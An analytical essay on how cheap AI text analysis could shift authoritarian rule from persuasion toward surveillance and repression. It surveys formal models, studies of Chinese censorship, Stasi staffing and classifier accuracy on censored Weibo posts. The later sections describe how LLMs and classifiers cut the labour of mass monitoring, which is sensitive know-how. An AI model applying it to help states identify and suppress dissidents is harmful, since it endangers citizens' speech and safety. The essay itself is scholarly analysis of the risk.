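# How cheap AI content analysis could change the strategies authoritarian states use for control

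## How authoritarian governments stay in power

An authoritarian government is one that its people have no fair chance to vote out. To keep them from removing it by other means, it can broadly either persuade them that it deserves to rule or make opposition too dangerous to try. Most such governments do both to some degree. Over the past few decades many have leaned toward persuasion, partly because watching and punishing everyone requires a lot of staff. Artificial intelligence (AI) can now read, sort and write text very cheaply. If it can read everyone's messages for almost nothing, will governments that now rely on persuasion turn to watching and punishing everyone?

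In *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, Truex asked a similar question of Margaret Roberts and Jennifer Pan, two leading scholars of Chinese censorship. Neither gave a firm answer. Roberts thought automated reading could strengthen autocrats by making them less dependent on human monitors, who have their own motives, but she expected citizens and governments to keep adapting to each other. Pan was not sure that monitoring would get easier overall, because the same AI models also produce far more text for a government to sort through.

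Authoritarian governments' strategies for staying in power range from influence operations to full control. Influence operations are state efforts to shape what people believe or notice, at home or abroad, through propaganda, distraction and selective censorship. Under full control, the state can read most communication, identify who wrote it and act against that person. A government that can scan every message but cannot identify the writers, or has no officers to send after them, lacks full control and only learns in detail what people think.

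Most authoritarian governments fall somewhere between ruling by persuasion and ruling by fear. In *Spin Dictators*, the economist Sergei Guriev and the political scientist Daniel Treisman distinguish rulers who rely mainly on persuasion from "fear dictators" such as Kim Jong Un of North Korea. They also distinguish persuasion-based rulers from Xi Jinping of China, whom they count among the masters of high-tech repression. China is the most important mixed case here because its government uses persuasion, distraction, censorship and arrests, all on a very large scale.

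### Four tools of rule

In *A theory of informational autocracy* (Guriev and Treisman, 2020), the ruler can spend money on propaganda, censorship, buying off elites, and repression.

Propaganda is material that the state puts out to improve its own image. When the Russian economy does badly, for instance, Kremlin spokesmen have tended to blame foreign enemies rather than deny the bad news. Censorship keeps other people's material from the public, and can do so without a ban. Viktor Orbán's government in Hungary withheld state advertising from critical radio stations, which left them open to takeover by its allies. Buying off elites means paying for the silence of people who can see how badly the government performs. In Peru, Alberto Fujimori's intelligence chief, Vladimiro Montesinos, paid television stations million-dollar bribes to slant their coverage.

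Repression makes it harder or more dangerous to oppose the government, through surveillance, arrest, violence or the threat of them. It can be preventive, stopping opposition from organising, or reactive, responding to a protest already under way. The authorities in Russia and Morocco, for example, have used short detentions preventively to disrupt opposition events.

Rulers fund all four tools from the same budget. This leaves less for the public to consume, and people judge a ruler partly by how well they live, so heavy spending on control can itself make a ruler look incompetent. The tools also affect one another. In *How Modern Dictators Survive*, Guriev and Treisman treat censorship and payments to the elite as substitutes, because either one silences people who know the ruler is incompetent, and both as complements of propaganda. A large fall in the price of one tool should therefore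 change how much a ruler spends on the others. The next section covers formal models of this effect.

### Rule by fear and rule by information

Twentieth-century dictators mostly wanted people to see their violence. When Francisco Franco of Spain wished to advertise a prisoner's fate, he sentenced them to death by garrotte, with press coverage. Guriev and Treisman (2019), in *Informational Autocrats*, offer a reason for this besides cruelty. A state with few police catches only a small share of disloyal acts, so its punishments must be horrifying enough to make up for the low chance of detection. By the same reasoning, a government that could detect nearly every disloyal act could deter people with much milder penalties. Full control by AI might therefore involve little of the spectacle that people associate with Stalin or Franco.

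Sergei Guriev and Daniel Treisman use the term "informational autocracy" for a newer type of authoritarian rule, in which leaders stay in power by convincing the public that they are competent and use little open violence. They counted as clear cases leaders of nondemocracies with fewer than five political killings a year and no more than 100 political prisoners at the peak. Hugo Chávez in Venezuela, Rafael Correa in Ecuador and Vladimir Putin in Russia all met these criteria at the time. Such rulers hold elections, tolerate some opposition and disguise the repression they still use. Lee Kuan Yew of Singapore, a pioneer of the method, criticized Malaysia's Mahathir Mohamad for arresting an opposition leader under a security law when an ordinary criminal charge would have looked better. Other governments have charged opponents with disrupting traffic or illegal elk hunting.

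Guriev and Treisman's study of public speeches by eighteen leaders suggests that informational autocracy is a distinct type of rule. Violence-related words made up 1.41 percent of the total for overt dictators and 0.51 percent for informational autocrats, close to the 0.65 percent for democrats. The sample is small and Guriev and Treisman chose it by hand, so the result illustrates the distinction more than it proves it.

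Survey evidence fits the theory that a small, well-informed elite sees through the ruler while the wider public does not. In the Gallup World Poll, an annual survey covering more than 120 countries, highly educated people in censored countries were less likely than others in their country to call the media free, by up to almost 8 percentage points. The gap disappeared where the press was free. Educated people in authoritarian states also approved less of their leaders than less educated people did. Respondents in these states may hide their views, but fear alone would produce this pattern only if less educated people were more afraid.

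The cross-national record suggests that many rulers moved away from open violence, and Guriev and Treisman put most weight on education in explaining why. As more citizens acquire the skills to organise, it becomes hard to repress all the potential rebels. They also point to the economic damage of terrorising productive people when the economy depends on innovation and mobile capital, the international human rights movement, communications technology that makes visible brutality more damaging to rulers, and the fading appeal of the ideologies that once justified violence. Their evidence that education rose as violence fell is a correlation, and they do not try to measure each cause separately.

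The effect of AI depends heavily on which of these causes mattered most. Cheap monitoring could plausibly remove the difficulty of keeping track of millions of capable people, but it would not directly help a ruler whose reputation suffers when the police kill someone.

Rulers who stay in power by controlling information are vulnerable to both recession and growth. A recession is hard to hide from people who have lost their jobs, while steady growth enlarges the educated class that the ruler has to bribe or silence. Some rulers go back to force. After the attempted coup of 2016, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's government in Turkey detained tens of thousands of people. A return to force would undo the reduction in prisoners and killings under the newer rulers, which Sergei Guriev called "really good" in Democracy Paradox's *Sergei Guriev Revisits Spin Dictators* (2023), while insisting that these rulers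 are still dictators.

### Fear, friction and flooding

Censorship can lean toward persuasion or force. *Fear, Friction, and Flooding* (Roberts, 2014) distinguishes three ways it works. Fear deters people who know that a topic is off limits and what may happen if they raise it. Friction makes information slower or more tedious to reach. Flooding means publishing large amounts of distracting or favourable content so that unwelcome information is harder to find.

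The Chinese government's treatment of Google is an example of friction. In 2010 Google stopped censoring its results in China and redirected users to its Hong Kong site. The government blocked that site and slowed Google's other services, so that only about a quarter of requests to Gmail got through. Google's share of the Chinese search market fell from almost 25 percent in 2010 to 3 percent in 2013. Google was already losing to its Chinese rival Baidu, so the slowdown cannot explain the whole fall. But many of the young users Roberts interviewed had changed services without knowing that the government was causing the delays. Some of those who did know kept using Google as a protest.

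For flooding, Roberts draws on Chinese propaganda documents about a disputed chemical plant. Local officials gathered studies that found little environmental risk, supplied them to as many newspapers as they could, and hired experts to post in online forums. (Governments also pay for favourable posts on a much larger scale, a practice that returns with AI-generated propaganda.)

Roberts concluded that friction and flooding account for most of censorship's effect in China, and that fear often backfires because people learn from it that there is something worth finding. But Roberts told Farrell, in *China is weaponizing online distraction*, that visible censorship often does chill speech, and that the government has to weigh this against the backlash. It does so largely by directing fear at journalists and prominent users and leaving inconvenience to deter everyone else, as Roberts explained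 to Chen (2020) in *Molly Roberts on Censored*. Frightening only these groups takes few watchers, but extending fear to the whole population would require cheap machine reading.

Friction works only on people who do not care very much. People look harder for information in a crisis, or when a government suddenly takes away something they enjoy. *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information* (Hobbs and Roberts, 2018) finds that such a sudden loss can lead people to learn how to evade censorship. When China blocked Instagram, downloads of software for getting around the block jumped, and the same software gave users access to Twitter and Wikipedia. In all of this work, Roberts measured what information people reached, and told Chen that its effect on opinion and action is much harder to establish.

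### What Chinese censors removed

*How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2013) found that Chinese censors allowed criticism of the government, contrary to what most observers had assumed. The researchers used software to download posts from 1,382 Chinese websites during the first half of 2011, before the censors reached them, and later checked which had disappeared. Censors had removed about 13 percent. The researchers also identified 87 bursts of discussion and traced each to an event. Some events had what they called collective action potential, meaning that they involved protests or crowds, people who had organised protests before, or nationalist feeling of a kind that had already brought people onto the streets.

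Chinese censors removed about 80 percent of posts about three events, including the arrest of the artist Ai Weiwei, but only about 10 percent of posts on three policy topics, including the one-child policy. Neither rate depended on whether the writer attacked or supported the state. One post that called a city government shameless and greedy survived, while another that condemned a bomber and praised official housing policy was deleted because it concerned the bombing. Censors even deleted a false rumour that iodised salt protects against radiation, apparently because it had sent crowds out to buy salt.

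This first study missed posts that websites held back before publication, so King, Pan and Roberts ran an experiment, reported in *Reverse-Engineering Censorship in China* (2014). They opened accounts on 100 social media sites, wrote 1,200 posts, and assigned them to the accounts at random. Writing about a collective action event raised the chance of censorship by roughly 20 to 40 percentage points. Criticising the government had no detectable effect, even in posts that named officials.

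The experiment also showed that the automated filters of the time contributed little. Two thirds of the sites automatically held some posts for review, apparently mostly by matching keywords, and this caught 40 percent of everything the team submitted. But the filters barely distinguished protest from other topics, and they held pro-government posts slightly more often than anti-government ones. In 2013, judging what a post meant still required human censors, who read the posts and corrected the filters' mistakes. The researchers estimated from a software firm's staffing advice that websites employed 50,000 to 75,000 censors, besides those working for the government. By 2020 Roberts was describing a more automated process, with software that stops images matching a database of banned ones.

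*Dilemma of Criticism*, a later article on Chinese media censorship, contrasts the emphasis on protest with a rival view, that the Communist Party tends to ban news that directly threatens its legitimacy. Both views could be true, since the first concerns ordinary users' posts and the second concerns news. The experiment is strong evidence about the posts, although it covered only four collective action events. It also did not measure arrests and self-censorship, which King and colleagues thought were the most important things their method missed.

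### What repression costs

Censors leave up much of the criticism they could delete. King and colleagues suggest that they do so because the leadership can use it to identify and replace corrupt or incompetent local officials. People who fear punishment stop supplying that information. This is the dictator's dilemma, in which fear makes people obey but also keeps the ruler from learning what they think. It is one of five drawbacks of repression that hold rulers back from using it. The dilemma also limits AI content analysis, which can only analyze what people still dare to write.

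Wages and equipment are the most obvious cost, and the one that cheap AI reduces most directly. King and colleagues cite estimates of 20,000 to 50,000 internet police and monitors in China, in addition to the censors at private firms.

The public anger that repression causes is harder to predict. Guriev and Treisman cite a count of 46 cases between 1989 and 2011 in which a government's violent response to an unarmed protest killed more than 25 people. The crackdown set off further mobilisation in 30 percent of them, but a ruler cannot know beforehand whether it will. These killings were very public, so quiet, early arrests based on intercepted messages might provoke less anger.

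Censorship and repression also damage the economy. North Korea can keep most outside information out partly because it trades so little. A country that depends on trade and research loses business when it cuts its connections to the outside world, and it loses skilled people when it frightens them.

Finally, the agents who carry out repression may disobey. In 17 percent of those 46 crackdowns, members of the security forces defected. In an essay that Truex quotes, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has argued that autocracies are "limited in how repressive they can be" because they need people to carry out their orders, and that AI could remove this limit. It is already easy to imagine AI replacing the clerks who read messages, but the officers who make arrests can still refuse as long as they are human.

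## How a ruler chooses between persuasion and force

Three formal models of authoritarian rule give different answers about what happens when force becomes cheaper. If a ruler pays for propaganda, censorship, bribes and police out of one budget, one might expect cheaper policing to lead to more policing. Economists and political scientists have used models to find out what must be assumed for this to be true. In these models, each side chooses what serves it best given what it expects the other to do, and the modeller looks for an equilibrium, a set of choices that neither side would want to change on its own. The models cannot show what any real government will do.

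### Paying for control out of living standards

In *How Modern Dictators Survive*, the 2016 draft of their model, Guriev and Treisman assume that an informed elite with access to private media can see whether the ruler is competent, while the wider public has to judge from its own living standards, state propaganda and whatever the elite manages to tell it. If enough of the public concludes that the ruler is incompetent, it revolts and the ruler falls. The elite would also like to replace an incompetent ruler but is too small to do so alone.

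Living standards depend on taxes, public services and the economy, which reflects both the ruler's competence and luck. An incompetent ruler can therefore escape detection in a bad year, because bad luck could also explain it. But spending on control has visible effects on daily life. Guriev and Treisman point out that police officers who are busy intimidating journalists are not solving real crimes.

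Propaganda works in this model even though everyone knows that the ruler has a reason to lie. A competent ruler can demonstrate competence for free, while an incompetent one has to pay to fake it and sometimes prefers to spend the money elsewhere. A convincing show of competence is therefore some evidence that it is real. An incompetent ruler who survives long enough can even gain a good reputation while living standards fall.

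In Guriev and Treisman's model, a ruler can silence the elite by paying its members or by censoring them. Each method has its own equilibrium because members of the elite have to coordinate on whether to accept payment, so otherwise similar countries can end up with different methods. Guriev and Treisman contrast Morocco, whose monarchy has long preferred patronage, with Iran, which at the time had the strictest internet controls in the world. Where both equilibria exist, the ruler is more likely to stay in power by paying the elite.

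The ruler can equip police to deter revolt, but uses them against the general public only after bribes, censorship and propaganda have failed. This holds "so long as force is not too cost-effective". VoxEU's *The changing dictatorships* argues that violence can therefore be a sign to opponents that the regime is vulnerable, because only rulers who have run out of other methods resort to it.

In the published 2020 version, Guriev and Treisman shift the emphasis to the size of the informed elite. They conclude that informational autocracy prevails over open violence once the elite is large enough, and that democracy replaces it when the elite is too numerous to bribe or censor. Their 2018 draft of *Informational Autocrats* ties the form of rule to development. Repression remains more cost-effective than manipulation in poor countries, and manipulation fails in very modern ones. In countries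 between these extremes, the outcome depends on how well political messages reach ordinary people.

Relative cost matters in this model, but cheap machine reading would change more than one cost. It would make censorship cheaper, and the model treats censorship as part of persuasion. A ruler with cheaper censorship could silence a larger elite and so delay the transition to democracy. The savings would also leave more money for public services, which would make the ruler look more competent. The effect on force is less clear, because the police in this model put down attempted uprisings, and software that reads messages is a poor substitute for riot police. Cheap monitoring would lead the ruler to use force sooner only if it made stopping a revolt so much cheaper that the condition about cost-effectiveness no longer held.

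The two strategies are also harder to tell apart in practice than in the model. Guriev and Treisman cite Turkey as evidence that hard times lead to more censorship. Growth there fell from 7.8 percent in 2010 to 0.8 percent in 2012, while the number of journalists in jail rose from 4 to 49. But jailing journalists could just as well count as repression.

### Why cheaper force may change nothing

Guriev and Treisman build their model so that a ruler never combines information manipulation with repression in equilibrium. Yet Nazi Germany used both Goebbels's propaganda and Himmler's police. In *A Model of Censorship, Propaganda, and Repression*, Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2022) try to explain governments that do both, and they reach a surprising result about cost.

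A single citizen stands for the whole public. Conditions in the country are either good or bad, and before any news arrives, the probability that they are good is p. The citizen can go along with the government or defy it. Going along is worth 1 − x to the citizen if conditions are good, defying is worth x if they are bad, and the wrong choice is worth nothing. The citizen goes along only when the probability of good conditions is at least x, so x measures how hard the citizen is to persuade. Gehlbach and colleagues assume that p is smaller than x, so without further information the citizen defies the government.

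The government wants the citizen to obey whatever the conditions. It first chooses a level of censorship q, the probability that bad news gets blocked when conditions are bad. After seeing whether bad news got out, it decides whether to repress. Repression always works, but the government loses κ, a number between 0 and 1, by using it, and gains 1 if the citizen obeys. State media also send the citizen a message.

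Suppose that the citizen hears no bad news. Either conditions are good, which has probability p, or they are bad and the censors blocked the news, which has probability (1 − p)q. The probability that conditions are good, given the silence, is therefore

p / [p + (1 − p)q].

The citizen goes along if this is at least x. Solving for q gives the highest level of censorship at which silence is still reassuring:

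q̂ = [p/(1 − p)] · [(1 − x)/x].

Below the censorship level q̂, more censorship helps the government, because it doesn't have to use repression in response to bad news that it blocks. Above q̂, the absence of bad news no longer reassures people. State media would then have to admit to bad conditions often enough to make their good reports credible, and the government would lose people's support with each admission. The government does best by censoring exactly up to q̂ and repressing whenever bad news gets out. State media then don't need to carry any information and can praise the leader every night, because the government keeps control through censorship and repression. Gehlbach and colleagues use this result to explain propaganda too one-sided to persuade anybody, such as Russian state media's coverage of the conflict in Ukraine.

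Bad news gets out with probability (1 − p)(1 − q̂), which simplifies to 1 − p/x. (The paper misprints this in places as (x − p)/p.) The government represses with the same probability, and κ does not appear in the formula.

If p = 0.3 and x = 0.5, the citizen needs at least even odds that conditions are good, and q̂ is 3/7, or about 0.43. Out of 100 such situations, conditions are good in 30 and bad in 70. The censors block the bad news in 30 of the 70 and miss it in 40. A citizen who hears no bad news is therefore in one of 60 situations, half of them good, which just meets the citizen's threshold. The government represses in the 40 situations where the news gets through.

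If repression costs 0.5, the ruler's average payoff is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. If the cost falls to 0.1, the payoff rises to 0.96, but the ruler censors just as much and represses in the same 40 percent of situations. Once bad news is out, repression is worthwhile at any cost below 1. When there is no bad news, the citizen already obeys, so repression would be a waste at any cost.

Repression does increase when citizens are harder to persuade. If x rises from 0.5 to 0.6, q̂ falls to about 0.29 and the government represses half the time. At x = 0.75 it represses 60 percent of the time. The government censors less because sceptical citizens find silence reassuring only when censors rarely cause it. Repression also increases when citizens start with less confidence in the government (a smaller p). Gehlbach and colleagues suggest that Vladimir Putin's falling popularity may have had this effect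 in Russia in 2021. They warn against inferring that some autocrats repress because they can "get away with it" and others cannot. In their account, how much force a government uses depends on how hard citizens are to persuade, not on the cost of force.

This result assumes that censorship costs the government nothing except information. Suppose instead that running the censorship system has a flat cost of 0.1. When repression costs 0.5, the ruler in the worked example still keeps the censors, since the payoff is 0.70 with them and 0.65 without. When the cost of repression falls to 0.1, the payoff is 0.86 with censors and 0.93 without, so the ruler switches to dismissing them and repressing whenever conditions are bad, which is 70 percent of the time. But if the same technology also cuts the cost of censorship to 0.02, the ruler keeps the censors. With these values of p and x, censorship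 is worthwhile whenever its flat cost is below 0.3κ, so the result depends on which of the two costs falls faster.

### When the government can censor and see more

AI could also affect repression in this model without changing κ. New media sometimes spread faster than censors can keep up, so Gehlbach and colleagues also consider a government that cannot reach q̂. If the censors in the worked example could block only 20 percent of bad news, the government would have to repress 56 percent of the time until its censorship caught up. They offer this lag as an explanation for periodic waves of repression. Automated censorship would end such a wave sooner, so in this case better content analysis would lead to less open force.

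In an earlier version of the model, Gehlbach and colleagues found that a government that makes errors in censorship has to make its propaganda informative. Software that sorts messages more accurately than keyword filters would let state media publish uninformative propaganda again.

Machine reading should also let a government see more of what it hides from everyone else. In the main model, the government knows no more than the public, perhaps because local censors do not report what they remove, or because people keep quiet in the first place. An extension relaxes this assumption by adding a probability, φ (phi), that the government learns of bad news its own censors have blocked.

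This knowledge does not raise the highest payoff the ruler can reach. When the censors succeed, the citizen goes along without being forced, so a government that privately knows the truth does not need force. If the government acts on the knowledge anyway, it reveals what it knows, because the public can see whether the security forces mobilise and is reassured when they do not. That reassurance allows more censorship, up to q̂/(1 − φ). With φ = 0.5 in the worked example, censorship doubles to about 0.86, but the government still represses 40 percent of the time and its payoff does not improve. If φ is above 1 − q̂, here about 0.57, even total censorship cannot make up for what the government reveals. At φ = 0.9, a government that acted on everything it knew would repress at least 63 percent of the time, and would do better to ignore its private information.

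Seeing more does not necessarily make a ruler stronger, but this conclusion depends heavily on the kind of force that Gehlbach and colleagues allow, which falls on the whole public at once and in full view. A government that quietly detained the few people about to spread the news would reveal much less.

Gehlbach and colleagues come closer to such selective punishment in another extension, where an informed citizen, who can stand for a small elite, decides whether to tell everyone else that conditions are bad. The government threatens to punish this person whenever the news forces it to repress the public. With the right penalty, it can get almost exactly the amount of self-censorship it wants. They note that this seems to take little administrative capacity. If they are right, governments that appear to rule by information may depend on threats they seldom carry out, and could have done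 so before AI.

The cost of repression does matter in *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2024), a later paper by the same four researchers. In its model, the ruler first chooses how repressive a state to build, up to a maximum that depends partly on communication technology. A more repressive state can mobilise its police more cheaply against a challenge, but its people hide their opinions, so neither the ruler nor the opposition can trust public displays of support.

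When the maximum is fairly low, a ruler with no other way to prove popularity stops just short of the point where displays of support lose their value. If the maximum rises far enough, the ruler does better by jumping to a distinctly harsher level of control, skipping the levels in between, because easier mobilisation now outweighs the lost credibility. By this logic, steady improvements in monitoring could have little effect for years and then a large one.

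Managed elections affect how much repression a ruler chooses because they let the ruler demonstrate some real support, mixed with some fraud. When a repressive state is neither easy nor hard to build, rulers who hold such elections choose more repression than rulers who do not, so elections and repression are complements. When a repressive state is easy to build, rulers with elections choose the same amount of repression or less, and the two can become substitutes.

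Gitmez and Sonin treat repression and propaganda as complements in *The Dictator's Dilemma*. In their model, harsher punishment of opponents makes persuasion more effective, so the regime uses more propaganda. Removing the most sceptical citizens also leaves an audience that is easier to influence. AI content analysis could identify individual sceptics, and a ruler who used it that way would have reason to spend more on propaganda as well as on arrests.

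### Technology that helps both sides

Unlike these models, *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights* (Dragu and Lupu, 2020) includes an opposition that also gets better tools. It focuses on preventive repression, the kind that machine reading would help most.

The government chooses how much effort r to put into stopping the opposition from organising, while the opposition simultaneously chooses how much effort e to put into organising. (Dragu and Lupu write p for the opposition's effort, but p is already used above.) Prevention succeeds with probability S(r), which rises with r. If it fails, the opposition brings the government down with probability G(e), which rises with e. The government therefore falls with probability [1 − S(r)] · G(e). Each side wants to hold power but finds effort burdensome, and better technology, t, makes an extra unit of effort less burdensome for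 both.

The government and the opposition react to each other in opposite ways. If the government expects more organising, it does more to prevent it, because the danger is larger. In game theory, this makes the government's effort a strategic complement to the opposition's, meaning that it rises when the opposition's is expected to rise. If the opposition expects more prevention, it organises less, because it is more likely to be broken up before it can act. This makes its effort a strategic substitute for the government's.

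Better technology makes prevention cheaper, so the government does more of it. It also makes organising cheaper, which gives the government a second reason to increase prevention, since it expects a more active opposition. Dragu and Lupu prove that prevention always rises in equilibrium. The opposition's effort can rise or fall, because cheaper phones and messaging encourage it to organise while the prospect of heavier surveillance discourages it.

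Dragu and Lupu then solve a simple version in which S(r) = r, G(e) = e and the costs are r²/2t and e²/2t. The government's best choice is r = te and the opposition's is e = t(1 − r), so r = t²/(1 + t²) and e = t/(1 + t²). When t is low, better technology makes the government more likely to fall. The risk peaks at about 32 percent when t is √(1/3) (roughly 0.58), then declines as t rises further. People who expected the internet to bring down dictators and people who expected it to entrench them could each have been right for a time.

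They also solve two variants in which technology helps only one side. Messaging apps may help the opposition without giving the government much that it could not already get from the phone network. Facial recognition helps the government and does little for protesters. All three versions give the same result at t = 1, which makes it easy to compare what happens when t rises to 3:

| | Prevention (r) | Opposition effort (e) | Chance that the government falls |
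|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point, t = 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 25% |
| Technology helps both sides, t = 3 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 3% |
| Helps only the opposition, t = 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 19% |
| Helps only the government, t = 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 6% |

Prevention rises in every case, including when the technology benefits only the opposition. In that case the government is always worse off, even when it becomes less likely to fall, because it has to put more resources into protecting itself. Dragu and Lupu conclude that a government would block such technology if it could, and that governments able to let in tools of control while keeping out tools of mobilisation are more likely to stay in power. They mention China and Russia as states with well-developed abilities to do this. Their example does not fully support the conclusion about staying in power. At t = 3 the government falls less often when technology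 helps both sides than when it helps only the government. Keeping the tools from the opposition lets the government put fewer resources into prevention, which leaves its overall payoff slightly higher.

Guriev and Treisman attribute the decline in violence under authoritarian rule to rulers who learned to persuade. Dragu and Lupu's model offers a different explanation. A government that stops opposition groups from forming has no protests to put down, so killings can fall while surveillance and control increase. It is hard to tell the two explanations apart from counts of deaths and prisoners, since both would produce low numbers. Studies of whether protest movements succeed will also underestimate the government's advantage, because they leave out every movement that never started.

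### Why the models disagree

Gehlbach and colleagues treat repression as all-or-nothing. They assume that it always works and that the ruler already knows when it is worth using, so a lower cost has no effect. Dragu and Lupu treat repression as a matter of degree, so a ruler represses a little more each time the cost falls. Their view seems closer to what content analysis would do, because a government can gradually read more messages, follow more people and break up more groups. The claim that the difficulty of persuasion decides the mix of persuasion and force is more convincing for open crackdowns on the general public than for the early, quiet disruption of organisers.

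Dragu and Lupu's result is clear partly because their model leaves things out. In the model, prevention's only drawback is that it uses resources. It does not anger people, hide information from the ruler or make the ruler look incompetent. The model also has no propaganda, so the government cannot reduce opposition by becoming more popular. Adding any of these would give the ruler a reason to use less prevention, although it would not necessarily reverse the effect.

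Their model also uses a single cost for all of prevention, including collecting information, acting on it and paying the agents who do both. AI content analysis mainly reduces the cost of collecting information. In the version where technology helps only the government, suppose that reading and sorting messages makes up a fifth of the cost of prevention at t = 1. Making it free would be equivalent to raising t to 1.25, which would raise prevention from 0.50 to about 0.56. If it made up four fifths of the cost, making it free would be equivalent to raising t to 5. Prevention would rise to about 0.83, and the chance that the government falls would drop from 25 percent to about 3 percent.

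## The cost of reading everyone's messages

Reading is only one part of monitoring. Someone has to collect the messages, filter out the many of no interest, classify the rest, link the worrying ones to real people, and pass them to an official who decides what to do. AI makes classification much cheaper and helps officials prepare cases, but it does less for the other steps.

### Where AI saves labour

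Collecting messages costs the Chinese state very little, because platform companies already hold them and the law requires those companies to police their own users. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, describes a product from Tencent, the owner of WeChat, that can check nicknames, group chats and internal announcements inside workplace apps. AI makes more material worth collecting because it turns speech and pictures into text that software can sort. It does not help with end-to-end encrypted messages, because only the sender and recipient hold the keys. A government that wants those messages has to ban the app or get into the phone.

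Filtering messages was cheap long before large language models (LLMs), which are AI systems that can read, classify and write text. In September 2025, a live microphone caught Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin talking about organ transplants and very long lives. *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026) recounts how a WeChat user then joked to a colleague about "immortality". The message appeared on the user's desktop but vanished from their phone and never reached the colleague. Another user tried the same phrase, and WeChat blocked it too. WeChat appears to have used a simple list of banned words, which costs almost nothing to run, even on private chats.

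The labour used to go into classification, because somebody had to understand what a message meant. Baidu, the Chinese search company, sells a service whose models estimate how likely each item is to break the rules. Depending on the estimate, the software blocks the item, slows its spread or queues it for human reviewers, who handle satire, coded speech and anything else that depends on context.

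Platforms and states link messages to people mostly through records they already have, such as the details a user gave when opening an account. Software can also track a user's past behaviour. Tencent's system keeps a risk score for each user and raises the penalty for repeat offences. Baidu reports that it has worked with the police on more than 100 criminal cases involving fraud and cybercrime, and platforms could help the police with political cases in the same way.

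At the last step, AI can shorten the queue and write the summary that an official reads. Eefung, a company in Changsha that sells opinion monitoring to governments and businesses, advertises a tool that makes report writing more than ten times as efficient. This sales claim covers only the report, and a person still has to decide whether to send an officer.

### How many people it used to take

East Germany's Ministry for State Security (the Stasi) came closer than almost any other agency to watching a whole population by hand. In 1988 it had 91,015 full-time employees and 189,000 unofficial collaborators, according to the BStU, the German agency that looked after its files. *Citizen Spies* (DW, 2008) puts the collaborators at about one for every 100 East Germans. *Staatssicherheit* (Münkel, 2015) gives one full-time employee for every 180 inhabitants, compared with almost 600 inhabitants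 per KGB employee in the Soviet Union. China, with 1.4 billion people, would need about 7.8 million secret police officers to match the Stasi's ratio of full-time employees.

This comparison overstates the cost of reading, because the Stasi's payroll included passport officers and shop assistants on the housing estate where the Politburo lived. But the essays in Münkel's collection suggest that routine mass surveillance made the ministry so large. From the 1960s, only a fairly small part of the staff pursued opposition figures or watched critical writers and the churches, while general surveillance and its paperwork took up more and more people. The ministry's growth nearly stopped after 1983 because the state was running out of money.

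The shortage of people to evaluate messages was clearest in the Stasi's post and telephone departments. According to the Stasi-Mediathek, the Stasi archive's online collection, Stasi employees in postal uniforms worked in concealed rooms at 15 sorting offices and filtered all letter traffic by set criteria. According to an internal Stasi thesis, each of them sifted 4,000 to 6,000 items a shift in the 1970s, and one evaluator read about 800 letters a day. Münkel's collection describes the second number as hard to believe, given the handwriting and an ever longer list of things to look for. By the 1980s the Leipzig office had machines for opening and resealing letters that could handle up to 1,000 a shift, but the ministry lacked the staff to run such machines at full capacity everywhere and evaluate the opened letters. In the late 1980s the Stasi could have listened to at most 4,000 domestic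 calls at once, and it had far too few people to analyse them.

The Stasi had already mechanised part of its collection but did not have enough people to read what it collected. AI can do that reading, but it cannot replace informers as easily. East Germans hid their opinions in public, so the Stasi sent informers to listen at pub tables and family parties, where people spoke freely. Software can analyse only what people write down or say near a microphone.

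China's censors and opinion analysts are harder to count. The estimates of internet police and website censors that King and colleagues reported are more than a decade old. China Media Project's *China's AI Content Dragnet* (2025) reports that many firms employ thousands or tens of thousands of people, at their own expense, to meet the government's monitoring demands. Ryan and colleagues cite research by the Open Technology Fund that found more than 3,000 staffing companies recruiting and supplying censors in 2025. In their own sample of 100 job advertisements, the most common pay was 3,000 to 6,000 yuan a month (about $420 to $840), below the average wage in China's large cities.

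Opinion analysts tell clients what people are saying online and warn them when a story may get out of hand. They study *yuqing*, which roughly means public opinion, but ChinaFile's *Message Control* explains that in government purchasing documents the term implies that citizens' independent views are a threat officials must deflect. China Media Project traces the industry to a 2007 scandal, when parents looking for their missing children exposed brick kilns in Shanxi province that held more than 400 migrant workers, some of them children, in conditions close to slavery. Anger spread online faster than officials could contain it. By 2013 local governments made up 57 percent of the industry's clients. The German Marshall Fund's *Outsourcing Influence* (2026) describes opinion monitoring and management as a large for-profit business, closely tied to the party-state, that has since adopted generative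 AI.

Companies pay for much of this monitoring, so they keep much of the saving when AI makes it cheaper. The state gains because it can demand more thorough monitoring without driving the platforms out of business.

### What each kind of software can recognise

A keyword filter looks for exact strings of characters. It reliably catches a known slogan or a banned name, but it misses puns, new nicknames and words that sound like the forbidden ones. It also blocks harmless messages, such as posts condemning a banned insult, because it can't distinguish using a word from mentioning it.

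Ze, Hu and Prodani (2025), in *A Classification System Approach in Predicting Chinese Censorship*, tested how well several models could predict which posts censors had removed from Weibo, China's equivalent of Twitter. Their data contained 274,356 posts from 2012, of which censors had removed 9,755. The simplest model gave each post the score of its single most suspicious word. The words that appeared only in censored posts included "Hong Kong Revolution", but also "reputation", "monopoly" and "moron", probably by chance. Given one censored and one uncensored post picked at random, this model ranks the censored one as more suspicious about 77 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

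Trained classifiers do better than word lists. They learn from thousands of examples already marked as allowed or forbidden, so they can pick up combinations of words that no list contains. Ze and colleagues trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, on their Weibo posts, and it ranked the pairs correctly 94 percent of the time.

Ranking posts well is easier than deciding which ones to remove. The F1 score, the usual measure of such decisions, combines the share of flagged posts that belonged in the category with the share of posts in the category that the model found. BERT's average F1 score for the two categories, censored and uncensored, was 0.73 out of 1. Almost any model scores close to 1 on the uncensored posts, because they are about 97 percent of the total, so BERT's score on the censored posts must have been only about 0.5. By the same reasoning, the single-word model scored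 about 0.15 on the censored posts. Ze and colleagues suspect that censorship also depended on things the text does not show, such as the time of posting and the user's location.

A classifier is also limited to the kinds of censorship it was trained on, so when a new scandal breaks, someone has to label new examples and retrain it. With an LLM, an official can describe the new topic in a sentence or two, and the model can start sorting posts immediately.

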